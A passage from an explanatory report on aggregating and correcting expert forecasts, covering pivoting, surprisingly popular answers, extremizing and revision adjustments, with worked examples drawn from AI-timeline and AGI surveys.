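In the running example, a forecaster with a signal of 2030 believes 2033. She expects other people's signals to center on 2033, her best estimate of the truth, and she expects those people to move halfway from the consensus to their signals, as she did. Her guess for their average is therefore 2034.5. If all the forecasters reason this way, their forecasts average 2033 and their guesses average 2034.5. A researcher can then "pivot" by moving the average forecast further away from the average guess:

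pivoted date = average forecast + k × (average forecast − average guess)

With k at 2, this gives 2030, the average of the private signals, without anyone having to reveal or recover them.

For a large crowd, the right multiple k is 1/(pw), where p is the share of forecasters who have private information. If p and w are both one half, k should be 4. Since p and w can't be more than 1, k should never be less than 1. Palley and Soll suggested always using 1, which they called the minimal pivot. Rilling argued for 2 because it is the largest multiple that can't be expected to do worse than the plain average, whatever p and w are. When the right multiple is 1, using 2 overshoots by as much as the plain average falls short. When the right multiple is larger than 1, using 2 comes closer than the plain average.

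Rilling's multiple of 2 beat the plain average in all 12 experiments and beat every other method he compared in eight. The size of the gain varied a lot:

- When people estimated the bias of a coin after seeing some shared flips and some private ones, the typical error fell from 7.5 percentage points to 5.3.
- When they guessed the calories in pictured meals, it fell by 9%.
- When they gave probabilities for basketball games, the only future events in the set, it fell by 3% in one round of a tournament and by less than 1% in another.

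In one version of the coin experiments, all the informed people had seen the same extra flips, and the gain from pivoting was about 8% and not statistically significant. AI forecasters who have the same inside knowledge or rely on the same influential report are in much the same position. In Palley and Soll's supplementary results, pivoting worked best for coins with a bias near 50% and less well for those near 0% or 100%, which is a reason for caution when pivoting forecasts of unlikely catastrophes.

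Rilling also calculated which multiple would have worked best in each experiment. It was always more than 1, and more than 5 in half of them. A researcher therefore can't take the best multiple from one kind of question and apply it to another.

#### Pivoting an AI survey

Caviola and Saad's survey on the chance of digital minds by 2040 asked the questions needed for pivoting. The last two columns show the pivoted results, which are approximate because the method is meant for averages and the survey reported medians of the experts' own answers.

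| Expert group | Median answer | Average guess | Pivot with k = 1 | Pivot with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 50% | 32% | 68% | 86% |
| Digital minds research | 50.5% | 42% | 59% | 67.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 35% | 33% | 37% | 39% |
| Forecasting | 15% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The AI specialists and the forecasters started 35 points apart, and pivoting puts them 86 points apart. At least one group must be badly wrong, and the adjustment made both more extreme. Pivoting treats the whole gap between answers and guesses as a sign of private information, but here social pressure or self-selection could also have caused it.

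LEAP's question about "rapid progress" can't support a pivot, because it didn't ask panelists for their own probability.

#### Surprisingly popular answers

A related method for yes-or-no questions picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they expected others to answer. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted, so the method picked the correct answer.

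Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People who know these figures but aren't sure of the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say yes. If the actual share is 60%, it is lower than predicted, which suggests the answer is "no" even though most people said yes.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. Errors fell most on state capitals, by 48%, and by 14% on general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues' results for art prices show the same double counting as the average of 20 forecasts. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, and each allowed for this separately. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging it to be worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

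In three studies, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) found weaker results for future events (*Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*). The table gives the share of correct predictions made by knowledgeable participants and by the statistical models published by the website FiveThirtyEight.

| Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Statistical model |
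|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 races in the 2018 US midterm elections | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

In each study, the method's advantage amounted to a handful of events. When Rutchick and colleagues included less knowledgeable people in the football study, the method did worse than a majority vote. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, an earlier study, reported a better result, but Lee, Danileiko and Vi found a coding error and published a corrigendum. With the error fixed, the method picked 170 of 256 winners, slightly fewer than a majority vote by the same people.

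*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that used questions of this kind. In it, 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted how many of their peers would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field this century. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

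Disagreement was therefore both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one, but that doesn't make it right. Michael and colleagues suggested that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect researchers' views. If so, the gap shows whose views were being heard, not who was better informed. AI has since progressed faster than almost everyone expected, much of it through greater scale, though companies have also added new training methods.

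Another statement in the survey, which will be easier to check, was that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Of the respondents, 61% agreed, more than they had predicted, so "yes" was the surprisingly popular answer. The result surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to fit that description.

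### Extremizing averaged probabilities

Researchers often push the average of several probability forecasts away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) did this with a single adjustable number in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. The usual version averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by that number. If the average log-odds correspond to a probability of 70% and the multiplier is 2, the combined forecast is 84%. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the method did better than several common ways of combining forecasts.

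In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected individual probabilities based on how often such forecasts had come true, then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the questions. This method needs past outcomes to set its parameters, and AI forecasting has few independent outcomes.

The case for extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so each gives a two-thirds chance that the next flip will be heads. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and the right combined forecast is three-quarters. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is still two-thirds.

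*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses the same coin to describe the correct adjustment, which pushes the forecast away from the experts' shared starting point. That starting point is one-half for the coin but usually not for AI milestones, so pushing a milestone forecast away from one-half can move it in the wrong direction.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that extremizing, at the rate that worked in geopolitical tournaments, might lower an estimate of about 20% to 10% or 7%. Suppose two experts both say 20% and have separate evidence. Combining their evidence gives about 9% if they both started from 40%, because the evidence lowered their estimates, but 36% if they both started from 10%, because it raised them. Anyone who extremizes an AGI forecast therefore needs to know the forecasters' starting estimates, which few surveys collect.

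A platform's scoring rule can also make extremizing look better than it is. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, analyzed a rule that multiplies a forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's life for which she had a forecast. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of that life and can't happen later. If it happens, the question closes and the early forecasts count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only half. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.168, while one who says 75% has a better expected score of 0.15. Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest forecast of 60% would score better, with 0.24 compared to 0.26.

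Questions about whether AI will do something by a certain date close early only if the answer is yes. Before copying an extremizing rule from a tournament, a researcher should check how the tournament scored its forecasts. Distortion from the scoring probably doesn't fully explain why extremizing worked. Sempere and Lawsen estimated that the distortion might be worth 10% to 20% of the score, and thought the team that won a US intelligence tournament with the help of extremizing would have won anyway.

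### Adjusting for overreaction and underreaction

If past data show that forecasters revise too much or too little, the researcher can apply the same pattern to their latest revision. The regression of forecast errors on revisions gives a constant a and a slope b, so

adjusted forecast = latest forecast + a + b × latest revision

Suppose a is zero and b is −0.4, which means the forecaster overreacts. She has just moved her forecast from 2036 to 2031, a revision of minus five years, so the adjusted date is two years later, 2033. For an average forecast that moves too little, b is positive and the adjustment continues in the direction of the revision. Kim and colleagues recommend this same correction for analysts, with b as their positive multiple.

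Borrowing the slope b from another field is risky. The average inflation forecast had a slope of about 1.2, partly because forecasters had separate information. That slope would be too high for a group whose members had all changed their forecasts in response to one public report.

The choice of slope makes a large difference to Kokotajlo's forecast. His probability of AGI by the end of 2027 rose from 23% in August 2026 to between 35% and 65% in November. If he overreacts with a slope of −1/3, the adjusted figure is between 31% and 51%. With the inflation slope of 1.2, it is between 49% and 115%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. Nobody has enough data to say which slope, if either, describes him.

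A borrowed slope can also change which group seems more bullish. On LEAP's scale for AI's impact by 2040, the experts' latest average is 8.06 and the superforecasters' is 7.89. Applying the inflation slope would raise these to 8.30 and 8.36, reversing the order only because the superforecasters' average had moved further.

Even a slope from the right field is useful only if it is estimated precisely. Suppose the true slope is −0.3 and the latest revision is five years. Leaving the forecast alone leaves an error of 1.5 years, but adjusting it with an estimated slope whose standard error is 0.4 introduces a typical error of two years. A full adjustment is justified only when the slope is clearly larger than its standard error, and estimates for AI forecasters are a long way from that precision.

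### What to report when the estimates are poor

For most AI forecasts, w, r and b are all guesses, so it is better to leave the forecasts uncorrected and show readers how much the answer depends on the values assumed.

#### Count sources as well as people

Suppose 20 forecasters publish dates. Twelve rely mainly on the same report and say 2029, five extend the same trend and say 2033, and the other three have separate reasons for 2035, 2038 and 2041. The median forecast is 2029. Counting each source once gives five dates, with a median of 2035.

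The median that counts each source once gives a lone forecaster's hunch as much weight as a careful report that convinced 12 people, while the median that counts each forecaster once gives the report 12 times as much. Neither is the right answer, but publishing both with a short description of each source lets readers judge the report for themselves. Grouping forecasts by source will be rough, because people don't always know where their views came from.

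#### Give a range across assumptions

In the running example, the researcher sees only a published average of 2033 and an earlier consensus of 2036. The table gives the best estimate under nine combinations of assumptions, all of which assume that signals are as precise as the consensus. The weights of 0.62 for exaggeration and 0.37 for herding come from the earlier model of forecasters who care about prizes and reputation.

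| How the 20 forecasters report | Separate evidence | Errors correlated at 0.5 | All the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 2028.2 | 2030.6 | 2031.9 |
| Honest | 2030.3 | 2032.1 | 2033.0 |
| Exaggerating | 2031.4 | 2032.8 | 2033.6 |

The full range spans more than five years, but evidence about the forecasters can narrow it. If nearly all of them cite one report, only the right-hand column is plausible, and the range shrinks to less than two years. If the researcher can't rule anything out, she should publish the whole range. Varying the assumed precision of the signals would widen it further.

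#### Put a trend model beside the judgement

A simple extension of the trend gives readers a figure that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, and such models have a decent record in other fields. In the three studies by Rutchick and colleagues, a statistical model beat every way of combining the participants' predictions. Forecasters whose predictions differ from the extended trend should be able to explain why, for example by naming a bottleneck that the trend leaves out.

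Averaging the two figures can bring the double counting back. Forecasters who extended METR's time horizons to get their dates have already used the trend, so a model fitted to the same time horizons belongs in their cluster and shouldn't count as a separate source.
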